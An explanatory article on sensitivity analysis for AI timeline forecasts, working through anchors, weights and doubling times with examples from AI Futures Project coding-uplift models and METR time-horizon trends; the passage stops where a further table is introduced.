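# Sensitivity analysis of forecasting models: anchors, weights and trend rates

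## Writing a forecast as a function of its inputs

Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a model's output responds when its inputs change. Engineers, epidemiologists and climate economists use it to find out which of their assumptions strongly affect a result and which hardly matter. The most common definition, which the textbook chapter *Sensitivity Analysis* takes from Saltelli and colleagues, is slightly narrower. Under that definition, the analyst works out how much of the uncertainty in a model's output comes from the uncertainty in each input.

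Either way, the analyst needs a function to work on. For a forecast it has the form

output = f(input₁, input₂, …, inputₙ)

A forecasting model can be written as a function f that turns inputs into an output. The inputs are the numbers or distributions that the forecaster must supply. The output is the forecast, such as a median arrival date or the probability of arrival by a given year. Once the function is written down, anyone can change one input, rerun the calculation and see how far the output moves.

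Many forecasts are not written as functions of their inputs. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. The survey shows that the answer depends on the definition, but not much more, because the respondents gave dates without their reasoning. To learn whether their dates would change if they expected computing power to grow half as fast, someone would have to ask them again. A single expert's considered hunch has the same limitation, because a critic cannot change one of its inputs and recompute the result. It may still be right. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, describes his earlier scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* as almost wholly a work of intuition and thinks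 it held up well.

An explicit function also helps explain why a forecast changed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed its modelled date for the full automation of coding three to five years later. Because both versions of the model were explicit, the forecasters could attribute most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up AI research, and a smaller part to new data.

A forecast written as a formula still depends on judgement. The group concedes that data support only some of its input values and that the rest are intuitive guesses. Its forecasters also adjust the result by hand. In December 2025, Eli Lifland moved his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. The function can include this adjustment as output = f(inputs) + δ, where δ is about a year and a half. A reader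 who thinks the adjustment is too large can then reduce δ like any other input.

### The basic formula

Forecasts of when something will arrive mostly draw on three kinds of input. Anchors are reference levels, namely the starting value today and the target value that counts as arrival. A trend rate is how fast the measured quantity moves from the first to the second, often given as a doubling time. A forecaster with several anchoring methods, meaning whole lines of reasoning that each set a target, gives each method a weight, which is its share of the final forecast. The weights sum to one.

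Suppose a quantity doubles every D months and goes on doing so. After t months it has grown from its starting value to start × 2^(t/D). Setting this equal to the target and solving for t gives the time to arrival, T:

T = D × log₂(target / start)

The logarithm is the number of doublings from the start to the target, and D is the number of months each doubling takes. If the forecaster has a yearly growth factor g instead of a doubling time, D = 12 / log₂(g).

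The December 2025 post by the AI Futures Project gives a simple example. A leading AI company had revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, on the scale of the whole world economy, around the end of 2031. In the formula, the target is 5,000 times the starting value, or 12.3 doublings. Growth of 4.1x a year means a doubling every 5.9 months, so reaching the target takes about 72 months.

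Doubling or halving either anchor moves the date by exactly one doubling time, however distant the target. Reducing the $100 trillion figure to $10 trillion brings arrival forward by only 20 of the 72 months. The wait depends on the anchors only through a logarithm, but it is directly proportional to the doubling time, so a 10% longer doubling time makes the wait 10% longer.

Weights enter one level up. When a forecaster combines several methods, the probability of arrival by date t is

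P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + wₖPₖ(t)

where P₁(t) is the probability from the first method alone and w₁ its weight. A forecast that uses a single method has no weights to vary, or, what comes to the same thing, it has given one method a weight of 1 and every other method 0.

### A three-input forecast of automated coding

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) contains a forecast simple enough to work through by hand. It concerns a milestone called Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI coding tools. The measured quantity is coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at such companies work with AI assistance.

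An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference at all. For this reason the forecasters extrapolate uplift minus one, the part of the speed that AI adds, and assume that this part grows exponentially. Let u be uplift today, U the uplift at Automated Coder and D the doubling time of (uplift − 1). Then

T = D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, D = 5 months and U = 20. The part to extrapolate therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

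T = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21 months

Counting from mid-August 2026, uplift reaches 20x in May 2028. The same inputs imply values that anyone can check along the way, with uplift at 3x in January 2027, 5x in June, 9x in November and 17x in April 2028. The forecasters assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Had they let uplift itself double at that rate, the climb from 2x to 20x would have taken 3.3 doublings and ended more than four months sooner.

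These inputs are one forecaster's medians from a single month. Kokotajlo had already moved his date for the milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and in November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their timelines again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The August version is still a useful worked example because its three inputs are public and its arithmetic fits on one line.

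### The larger model behind it

The three-input forecast is a simplified stand-in for the AI Futures Model. Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in that model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The model's inputs are projections of computing power and human research labour, an estimate of how much AI already helps, and assumptions about how quickly research gets harder. Its central variable is effective compute, the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains of better algorithms. As effective compute rises, AI systems can do a larger share of coding tasks, which speeds up research, improves the algorithms and raises effective compute further. The forecaster must also set the level of effective compute at which Automated Coder arrives. The AI Futures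 Project estimates this level in three ways, by extrapolating coding uplift, company revenue or time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate), and mixes the results by weight. Running the model many times with different draws of the inputs produces probability distributions for the dates of Automated Coder and several later milestones, up to superintelligence.

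The short formula differs from the full model in a few ways. In the full model, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) shrinks as Automated Coder approaches, and the growth of effective compute changes with automation, hiring and chip supply. The uplift at arrival is also an output of the simulation rather than an input, and is 32x in the median case. Kokotajlo set it at 20x in the short formula because he and his co-authors expect the true figure to be a little lower than their model implies.

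### Changing one input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis changes a single input and holds the others at their central values. The most basic measure is the derivative, ∂T/∂x, the change in the output per unit of change in input x. For the uplift formula the derivatives are

∂T/∂D = log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) = 4.25 months per month of doubling time

∂T/∂u = −D / (ln 2 × (u − 1)) = −7.2 months per 1x of present uplift

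∂T/∂U = D / (ln 2 × (U − 1)) = 0.38 months per 1x of target uplift

These figures are hard to compare, since a month of doubling time and a unit of uplift are different things. Elasticity removes the units. It is the percentage change in the output for a 1% change in the input:

elasticity = (∂T/∂x) × (x / T)

The doubling time has an elasticity of exactly 1, present uplift −0.68 and target uplift 0.36. On this measure the doubling time matters most.

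Derivatives and elasticities describe the function only very close to its central values, and the uplift formula curves sharply farther from them. The lowest figure Kokotajlo considers for present uplift is 1.04x. With a slope of −7.2 months per 1x, lowering uplift from 2x to 1.04x would delay arrival by about 7 months. The formula itself gives a delay of 23 months, because (uplift − 1) falls from 1 to 0.04 and must double more than four extra times to return to 1.

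A better measure for large changes is the swing, the difference in output between the two ends of an input's plausible range:

swing = |f(high value) − f(low value)|, with all other inputs at their central values

Lifland and colleagues provide values for such ranges. For present uplift, the lowest value, 1.04x, comes from the low end of a METR study's results. METR believes these results were biased downward because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The highest value, 4x, is the average answer in an internal survey at the AI company Anthropic. The company's surveys also suggest a doubling time of about two months, or about 3.5 months after correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period. The target is 20x in the short version and 32x in the full model.

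| Input | Central value | Range tried | Months to arrival at each end | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present uplift | 2x | 1.04x to 4x | 44.5 and 13.3 | 31 months |
| Doubling time of (uplift − 1) | 5 months | 2 to 5 months | 8.5 and 21.2 | 13 months |
| Uplift at Automated Coder | 20x | 20x to 32x | 21.2 and 24.8 | 4 months |

A tornado chart shows the same information as horizontal bars, one per input, with the longest at the top. A vertical line marks the central forecast, which here would be 21.2 months. The top bar would run from 13.3 to 44.5 months, reaching far to the right of the line, and the other two would each lie wholly on one side of it. The chart is named for the funnel shape of the stacked bars.

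Ranking the inputs by swing gives a different order from ranking them by elasticity. Present uplift has a lower elasticity than the doubling time but more than twice the swing, because the evidence about it is so poor. Between 1.04x and 4x, the quantity that the formula extrapolates varies by a factor of 75. A swing reflects both how strongly the function responds to an input and how uncertain the forecaster is about that input, so it is usually the right basis for deciding what to measure next. Better data on present uplift would narrow this forecast more than settling whether the target is 20x or 32x.

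A swing is only as reliable as its range, and the ranges above are lopsided. The range for the doubling time stops at Kokotajlo's own median of five months. He chose that figure partly out of deference to Lifland and to another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose sense is that uplift is growing more slowly than the surveys imply, so the range should also include values above five. Extending it to eight months, purely for illustration, roughly doubles the swing to 25 months, close to the swing for present uplift, without any change to the model. Readers of a tornado chart therefore need to know who chose the ends of the bars, and how, before they compare the lengths.

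Moving these inputs separately is also somewhat artificial. Someone who believes Anthropic's surveys should accept both the 4x and the faster doubling time of 3.5 months, and the formula then gives arrival in nine months. Global methods vary all inputs together, so they cover this combination, which one-at-a-time analysis misses.

A break-even value turns the question round. The analyst picks an output that would matter, for instance because it would change a decision, and solves for the input that produces it. Suppose the concern is arrival before 2028, about 16 months after the August forecast. Holding the anchors at 2x and 20x,

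D = 16 / log₂(19) = 16 / 4.25 ≈ 3.8 months

So the doubling time would have to be 3.8 months or less for arrival before 2028. That is faster than Kokotajlo's median but slightly slower than the corrected survey figure of 3.5 months, so a person who trusts the corrected surveys already expects arrival by then. With a doubling time of five months, arrival before 2028 would require either present uplift of about 3.1x, which is within the range of the evidence, or a target of about 10x, which is half the lower of the two figures the forecasters gave. Neither of their figures would bring arrival into 2027 unless another input also changed.

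Break-evens are often easier to argue about than swings, since nobody has to agree on a range first. In a note for METR, Kwa built a model with eight parameters to predict when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development, and its median was 2032. He then set one input at a time to a series of values, let the others vary over their distributions, and recorded the median year. Strict one-at-a-time analysis would hold the other inputs fixed. The two inputs that stood out were the rate at which further software improvements become harder to find and "automation slowness", the amount by which AI must improve before the automated share of tasks rises from 50% to 73%. Slowness on its own did not push the median into 2036 until it exceeded 3.6, which corresponds to a 37-fold gain in efficiency for that step. Kwa's range for this input ran from 1.5 to 4.2, so the break-even is within what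 he considered possible, though toward the high end. A sceptic who favours a date after 2036 could therefore argue for a slowness above 3.6.

The same exercise showed that, perhaps surprisingly, the date barely depended on how much research progress owes to labour as opposed to computing power. Kwa explains that both grow so fast in his model that shifting credit from one to the other changes little. When a model has dozens of inputs, findings like this let the forecaster fix the unimportant ones at a convenient value and concentrate on the others. By contrast, Kwa complained that in the full AI Futures Model, a single input, which governs whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier, could move the date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

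### Sensitivity, uncertainty and accuracy

Uncertainty analysis measures how wide the output is. The forecaster puts a distribution on every input, runs the model many times and reports the spread of results, without necessarily identifying where the spread comes from. The overall forecasts that Lifland and colleagues gave in August 2026, which combine the full model with each forecaster's own adjustments, differ greatly in width. Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for Automated Coder were January 2027 and April 2030, a little over three years apart. Lifland's were June 2027 and October 2070. Sensitivity analysis is meant to determine whether Lifland's long tail comes from the trend rate, the target or his allowance for unknown errors, which these percentiles alone do not show.

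A forecast can also be insensitive to its inputs, narrow in its spread, and wrong. A function that returned May 2028 for any inputs would have a swing of zero for every input, which is no reason to trust it more. Accuracy can only be checked against what happens, and sometimes that check comes quickly. By November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated, from a new METR report, that AI was already speeding up overall AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's distributions had put the probability of that much acceleration by that date below 4%.

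## Anchors: the starting value and the target value

The uplift formula has two anchors, present uplift u and the uplift U at which Automated Coder arrives. Splitting its logarithm separates their effects on the date:

T = D × log₂(U − 1) − D × log₂(u − 1)

The first term depends only on the target and the second only on the starting value, so a forecaster can calculate the effect of changing one anchor without knowing the other. On a logarithmic scale the two anchors have equally large effects, since doubling (U − 1) delays arrival exactly as much as halving (u − 1). In practice one anchor can matter far more than the other, because a much wider range of values for it is consistent with the evidence.

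### The target

Moving the target from Kokotajlo's 20x to the full model's 32x raises (U − 1) from 19 to 31, a factor of 1.63. That is 0.71 of a doubling, or about 3.5 months at five months per doubling. Each additional 1x matters less as the target rises, adding 0.38 months at 20x but only 0.23 months at 32x. Raising the target from 20x to 100x would delay arrival by only 12 months. People who disagree widely about how fast coding would go under full automation may therefore agree roughly on the date.

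This tolerance depends on the assumption of exponential growth. Raising the target from 20x to 32x lengthens the wait by 17% if the part of the speed that AI adds grows exponentially, but would lengthen it by two-thirds if that part grew by a fixed amount each month.

### The starting value

The slope for the starting value, −D / (ln 2 × (u − 1)), grows without limit as u falls towards 1, because the denominator shrinks towards zero. The table covers three starting values, with a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x. Its last column shows the delay if true uplift is 0.02x lower than the measured value.

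| Uplift today | Doublings to the target | Months to arrival | Delay if uplift is 0.02x lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 | 5 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 | 4 days |
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 | 1.5 days |

An error of 0.02x in the starting value, which no study of programmers could detect, hardly affects the forecast when that value is 2x but moves it by five months when it is 1.04x. Lowering the starting value from 2x to 1.04x delays the forecast date as much as raising the target from 20x to 476x.

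The formula gives an infinite wait when the uplift is exactly 1x and no answer when it is below 1x. METR (2026) found an uplift below 1x in its first trial of AI tools, run from February to June 2025. Experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, which is an uplift of about 0.84x. That result meant that nobody could yet use the formula to date Automated Coder's arrival, not that Automated Coder would never arrive.

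A starting value also needs a date, because the time to reach the target value runs from the day of the measurement. If the trend holds, treating a six-month-old measurement as today's puts the forecast date six months too late.

### Evidence on present-day uplift

The lowest of these starting values comes from METR's second randomised trial, which began in August 2025. METR paid 57 developers to work on their own open-source projects. The developers described each task in advance, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for it, and the developers recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time per task by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 newcomers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

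Work that takes 18% less time goes 1/0.82 = 1.22 times as fast, and work that takes 4% less time goes 1.04 times as fast. These speedups differ by less than 0.2x, but the formula gives them arrival dates 12 months apart, a larger gap than the eight months between the dates for 2x and 4x. The intervals around both results also extend below 1x, where the formula fails.

METR considers the trial an unreliable guide to the current effect, mainly because of the people and tasks it missed. A growing number of developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. Others found it hard to report their time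 because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR thinks the estimates are probably a lower bound, although the selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks.

Even if developers hold back only a minority of their work, it could matter a lot when the uplift is this close to 1x. Suppose, for illustration, that they hold back a fifth, and that AI makes this fifth ten times faster and the rest 1.04 times faster. Total time then falls to 0.8/1.04 + 0.2/10 = 0.79 of what it was, an uplift of 1.27x, and the forecast arrival moves from 44 months away to 31.

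Self-reports give higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how much faster AI made them and how much more value it let them produce. The two measures can differ because people with AI take on work they would otherwise have skipped. Someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand has a speed-up of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9x, even if the website is nearly worthless. The median answer was 3x for speed but between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the wording. Using the answers about value in the formula delays the forecast arrival by 5 to 12 months.

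These answers are also open to doubt. In the first trial, participants overestimated the effect of AI on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own employees, who know that result well, reported lower gains in value than any other group in the survey. The response rate among people METR emailed was only about 2%. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could look at published work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

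Anthropic published its figure of 4x in April 2026, in the system card (a report on capabilities and risks) for its model Claude Mythos Preview. The figure is the geometric mean of technical employees' estimates of their productivity compared with having no AI. According to METR, it came from a poll of 130 people on Slack. Anthropic said the answers varied widely. It took the result seriously but warned that faster work on individual tasks does not speed up research by the same factor, partly because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and concluded that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, citing its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

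It is also unclear what 4x means. Greenblatt distinguishes several meanings in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. "Serial labour acceleration" of 4x means that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone do everything, including meetings, four times as fast. "Parallel" acceleration of 4x means that AI is as useful as having four times as many similar employees, which is much less useful. 4x could also mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, but this measure gives little information about work that nobody would have done without it.

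Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that serial acceleration was about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. If he came to believe the figure was 4x, his median wait for Automated Coder would fall from four years to about 1.3 years. He attributes almost all of this change to AI being further along than he had thought, which moves the starting anchor, and very little to faster progress from here. Kokotajlo's formula moves the date by only about 12 months for the same change in uplift, so Greenblatt's forecast is considerably more sensitive to this input.

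The most recent self-reports are higher still. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees using its most capable internal model reported that AI made them around 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. With u = 12, the formula predicts Automated Coder within four months. METR's November report put the company's overall acceleration at about 2x, and METR regards the polls as very weak evidence. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that employees put little effort into their answers and that individual productivity gains don't translate into equal gains for the company.

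### Inferring uplift from merged code

Kwa tried in July 2026 to avoid self-reports altogether. He began with Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day (that is, adding it to the company's shared codebase) as they did between 2021 and 2024. Since coding is only part of research, he needed a rule for combining it with everything else. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas production function, which economists use for output that needs more than one input:

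research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If AI does nothing for other work and multiplies code output by M, research output rises by a factor R:

R = M^β = 8^0.5 = 2.83

The exponent β is the weakest part of this calculation. Kwa set it at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. The result is 1.9x at β = 0.3 and 4.3x at β = 0.7. His main claim, that researcher uplift exceeds 2x, holds only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on coding.

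He did vary a second assumption, which is how easily code can stand in for other research work. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low value means that extra code is of little use without more of everything else, as with left and right shoes, and a high value means that one can largely replace the other. Cobb-Douglas sets σ = 1. Between σ = 0.5 and σ = 2, researcher uplift stays between 2.75x and 2.91x. If code is a poor substitute, AI must be making coding enormously faster to produce eight times as much of it while researchers spend most of their time elsewhere. If code is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough because researchers switch to coding. The two effects nearly cancel. Near σ = 1,

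change in ln R ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

At M = 8 the bracket is only 0.08, so raising σ by 1 changes researcher uplift by about 2%. This stability is partly luck, since with a fourfold increase in code the same change in σ would shift the result by about 11%.

Kwa's figures cannot go directly into the forecast, however, because Kokotajlo's target of 20x refers to coding, while Kwa's 2.83x refers to research as a whole. Under Cobb-Douglas with β = 0.5, a coding uplift of 20x corresponds to a researcher uplift of only 4.5x. The formula needs the current speed-up per hour of coding as its starting value, and the amount of merged code barely constrains it. The value is 4.8x if σ = 2, 8x if σ = 1 and 23x if σ = 0.5. Starting from 4.8x, the formula puts arrival 12 months away, while 23x is already past the target. The choice of σ therefore decides the forecast, although it barely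 affects the estimate of uplift for research as a whole.

All of these results treat a line of code written today as equivalent to one written before 2025. If AI speeds up routine code much more than critical code, Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI-written code may also be wordier. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Dividing the increase in code by 1.83, Kwa's rough central estimate of this effect, leaves 4.4 times as much code and a researcher uplift of 1.8x to 2.1x. Researchers may also be producing code that is barely useful, or writing more code because coding has become fun.

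Kwa still puts researcher uplift at around 2.5x, though he notes that others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds 2x plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from a single metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5x, which gives a researcher uplift of only 1.6x with β = 0.5. Kwa replies that code per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, by which time AI wrote most of it, so he thinks wordiness cannot explain much of the later rise to eightfold. That is a reasonable answer on wordiness, but it does not address how much of the extra code was worth writing.

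### Choosing what to measure

The choice of which quantity to extrapolate determines both the starting value and the target value. A time horizon, for example, depends on a success rate and a set of tasks. In December 2025, METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported. The first figure is 10.7 times the second, a gap of 3.4 doublings. If horizons doubled every four months, to take a round number, a forecaster who measured today's systems at 50% but set a target that requires 80% would predict arrival about 14 months too early.

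The choice of tasks can matter even more. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's own set. At the same illustrative rate, the horizon would take 17 months to grow that much. The author had expected it to be only about four times longer and now considers well over 100 times plausible.

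The difference between benchmark tasks and real work also affects the target value. Anthropic used a set of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not be speeding up research much. Claude Mythos Preview passed the level Anthropic equated with eight hours of expert work on every task, and the 40-hour level on two-thirds of them. Yet the company judged that the model was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers, especially the senior ones. Employees said it was weak at managing ambiguous week-long tasks, understanding the organisation's priorities and checking its own work. A forecaster who had used those benchmark levels as the target would have concluded too early that it had been reached.

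The difficulty is more fundamental for time horizon, because the AI Futures Project is unsure whether any finite horizon corresponds to Automated Coder. METR can measure a horizon only on tasks that someone can write down and score. A company that replaces its programmers with AI needs it to do all of their work, including whatever those tasks leave out. If longer tasks never capture the missing work, no horizon is long enough. Uncertainty about a finite target is tolerable on a logarithmic scale, since raising the target from a year of work to a century adds fewer than seven doublings, but an exponential trend never reaches an infinite target.

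Partly for this reason, the group now prefers coding uplift, whose target it considers much less uncertain. A reader commenting on its August post questioned whether that solves the problem, pointing out that speeding up human programmers, by however much, does not show that AI can produce anything without them. In the full model, the forecasters assume that AI eventually takes over every coding task. They describe the automated share of tasks with an S-shaped curve whose ceiling is slightly above 100%. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, humans would always remain better at some important coding tasks, which the forecasters consider unrealistic.

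## Trend rates: how the estimated speed of change moves the date

If a quantity must double n times to get from its starting value to the target, an error of ΔD in the doubling time moves the arrival date by n × ΔD. A twofold error in an anchor moves the date by only one doubling time.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time-horizon series and gave an example that starts from OpenAI's o1, with a 50% time horizon of 39 minutes, and ends at a target of 167 hours, about a month of full-time work. That is eight doublings, or 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days. Halving o1's horizon would add 0.6 years to the wait, while a doubling time twice as long would add 4.8 years.

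This comparison overstates the rate's influence, because a twofold error in the rate was much less likely than a twofold error in the level. The fitted doubling time was 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240. In a note for METR (2026) on the limits of the method, Kwa puts the usual error on a single model's horizon at about a factor of two in each direction. Over eight doublings, the interval for the rate produced a range of about 19 months in the forecast date, and the error on the level produced a range of about 14 months.

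As the target gets nearer, fewer doublings remain, so uncertainty about the doubling time moves the date less and its effect gets closer to that of uncertainty about the current horizon. In January 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, five doublings short of a month. By then the interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) and the interval for the model's horizon (170 to 729 minutes) each spread the forecast date over about nine months.

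### Three doubling times from one table

METR estimates the rate by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date. The slope depends on where the data start. The doubling times that METR (2026) published in January, using an enlarged set of tasks called Time Horizon 1.1, are 196.5 days for data since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024.

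The table below applies each rate to Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, counting from the model's release on 24 November 2025. A working month is 167 hours, and a working year is 2,000 hours.

| Data since | Doubling time | Horizon of a working month | Horizon of a working year | Horizon in November 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | July 2028 | July 2030 | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | September 2027 | December 2028 | 255 hours |
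| 2024 | 88.6 days | February 2027 | December 2027 | 1,610 hours |

The choice of window moves the date for a working month, which is five doublings away, by almost 18 months. It moves the date for a working year by 30 months, because that target is 8.6 doublings away. For any target, the slowest rate gives a wait 2.2 times as long as the fastest.

The last column behaves differently. After time t the level is start × 2^(t/D), so the doubling time sits in the exponent, and the ratio between two forecasts also grows exponentially:

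ratio of levels = 2^(t/D₁ − t/D₂)

After two years the fastest and slowest rates give horizons 23-fold apart, and after four years the gap would be about 530-fold. Epidemics grow in the same way. If infections double every three days rather than every four, they grow a thousandfold in 30 days rather than 40, but on day 30 the faster epidemic is almost six times as large. Two forecasters with different rates will therefore seem much further apart when they forecast the level in 2029 than when they forecast the date a given level will be reached.

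### Choosing the window

A longer window includes more models to fit but may average over periods when the pace differed. METR's figure for 2019 onwards also depends on older measurements of GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not test again on the new tasks. METR gives no interval for the 2024 figure.

Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem while designing the series. Their exploratory data gave a doubling time of about six months for 2023 to 2025 but about three months for 2024 alone, so they did not trust either for extrapolation. They wrote 66 very short tasks, some taking a person only a second or two, so that they could measure models back to 2019. The longer series was smoother, and 2024 had much less influence over its slope.

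There is now fairly good evidence that the pace changed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, finds a 40% acceleration in METR's series in October 2024 and a 90% acceleration in its own capabilities index in April 2024. Both roughly coincide with the rise of models trained to reason at length. If the October date is right, even a window that starts in January 2024 mixes two rates. METR's January table also shows the record horizon rising from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes in November, a doubling every 113 days.

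A forecaster who extrapolates at 196 days per doubling is therefore predicting a slowdown, and should have a reason for it. Kwa and colleagues suggested that training models to act as agents may have produced a one-time gain, and that developers may be unable to keep multiplying the computing power they use. They also expected that automating AI research would speed progress up. Choosing a different window of data can't settle these questions, because they are about what happens after the data end.

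The estimated rate also depends on which tasks are measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found doubling times between two and six months across scientific questions, mathematics contests and software. Over five doublings, the difference between the shortest and longest of these moves the forecast date by 20 months.

### Errors that tilt the trend

If a task set is unusually easy, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, so the fitted line moves up but its slope hardly changes. This is why Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

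Errors that fall mainly on weak models or mainly on strong ones are more harmful, because they change the slope of the trend line. One example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of real software problems whose annotators estimated how long each would take an engineer who already knew the code. Kwa and colleagues counted the easiest group as taking 3.9 minutes each, but their own contractors averaged 33 minutes on four of those problems. Underestimating the time needed for easy tasks made weak models look weaker than they were. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 0.83 minutes on this collection and 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks, whereas o1 had horizons of 51 and 39 minutes. Between these two models, the horizon grew by 5.9 doublings on SWE-bench Verified and by 2.6 on METR's tasks.

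METR changed its own tasks in January 2026, with a similar but milder effect. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Over the five doublings to a working month, this brings the date forward by almost six months, although the AI systems had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and considers the new set an improvement.

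An error in the final measurement changes the estimated trend less when the series is longer. Suppose Claude Opus 4.5's true horizon is half the measured one, so that one of the apparent doublings never happened. From GPT-2's two-second horizon there were 13.2 doublings, and losing one lengthens the doubling time by 8%. From GPT-4 in March 2023 there were 6.5, and the doubling time lengthens by 18%. Over the nine months to November 2025 there were only 2.4, and it lengthens by 71%.

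This is a realistic worry, since METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and has estimated the times for the rest. Kwa thinks such errors barely affect the long-run trend, because the longest tasks take about 10,000 times as long as the shortest. But he relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that a systematic error in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. They can both be right, since Cunningham's warning concerns only the last year of the series.

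### Why the rate and the current level move together

A least-squares line always passes through the centre of its data, the point with the average date x̄ and the average logarithm of the horizon ȳ. If resampling the data makes the slope steeper, the line pivots around a point near that centre, and the fitted level at the end of the series rises. The arrival date is

arrival = x̄ + D × (log₂(target) − ȳ)

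The forecast multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings from the centre of the data to the target, which is more than the number of doublings left from today.

Four models set new records in METR's January table during 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. A line through them has a doubling time of 120 days and reaches a working month in June 2027. The line's centre is in late June 2025, at 149 minutes, which is 6.1 doublings below a working month. Making the doubling time 10% longer while keeping the line on its centre delays arrival by 73 days. If the November 2025 level is held fixed instead, the delay is 58 days.

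A related mistake is to draw the slope and the current level separately, each from its own range. Some draws then pair a steep slope with a low current level, which the data make unlikely. The two errors partly cancel, so the spread of dates is too narrow. It is better to resample the data, refit the line and read off the date each time, because each slope is then paired with the level from the same fit.

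### METR's tests of its own assumptions

In 2025, Kwa and colleagues perturbed their data 10,000 times for each source of error, refitted the trend and recorded when the horizon would reach one month. They resampled the tasks, the runs and the models, changed the weighting of similar tasks and the settings of the fit, and multiplied each task's length by a random factor drawn from the variation in human times. The central estimate was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. When they used only the trend for 2024 and 2025, half of the probability fell in late 2026 or 2027. Changing the window moved the date by roughly the width of the interval, although they had little confidence in the shorter trend because it was based on seven frontier models.

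The choice of success threshold also had little effect on the rate. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%, but they doubled every 204 days, compared with every 207 days at 50%. The authors also said that most of their uncertainty came from future changes in the trend and from differences between their tasks and real work, neither of which the perturbations covered.

In March 2026, METR (2026) tested the method again, examining the horizons of individual models rather than doubling times. The horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the longest at 12 hours, was the most sensitive because few tasks were long enough to challenge the model. The last column below converts each change into a delay at a fixed rate of 131 days per doubling.

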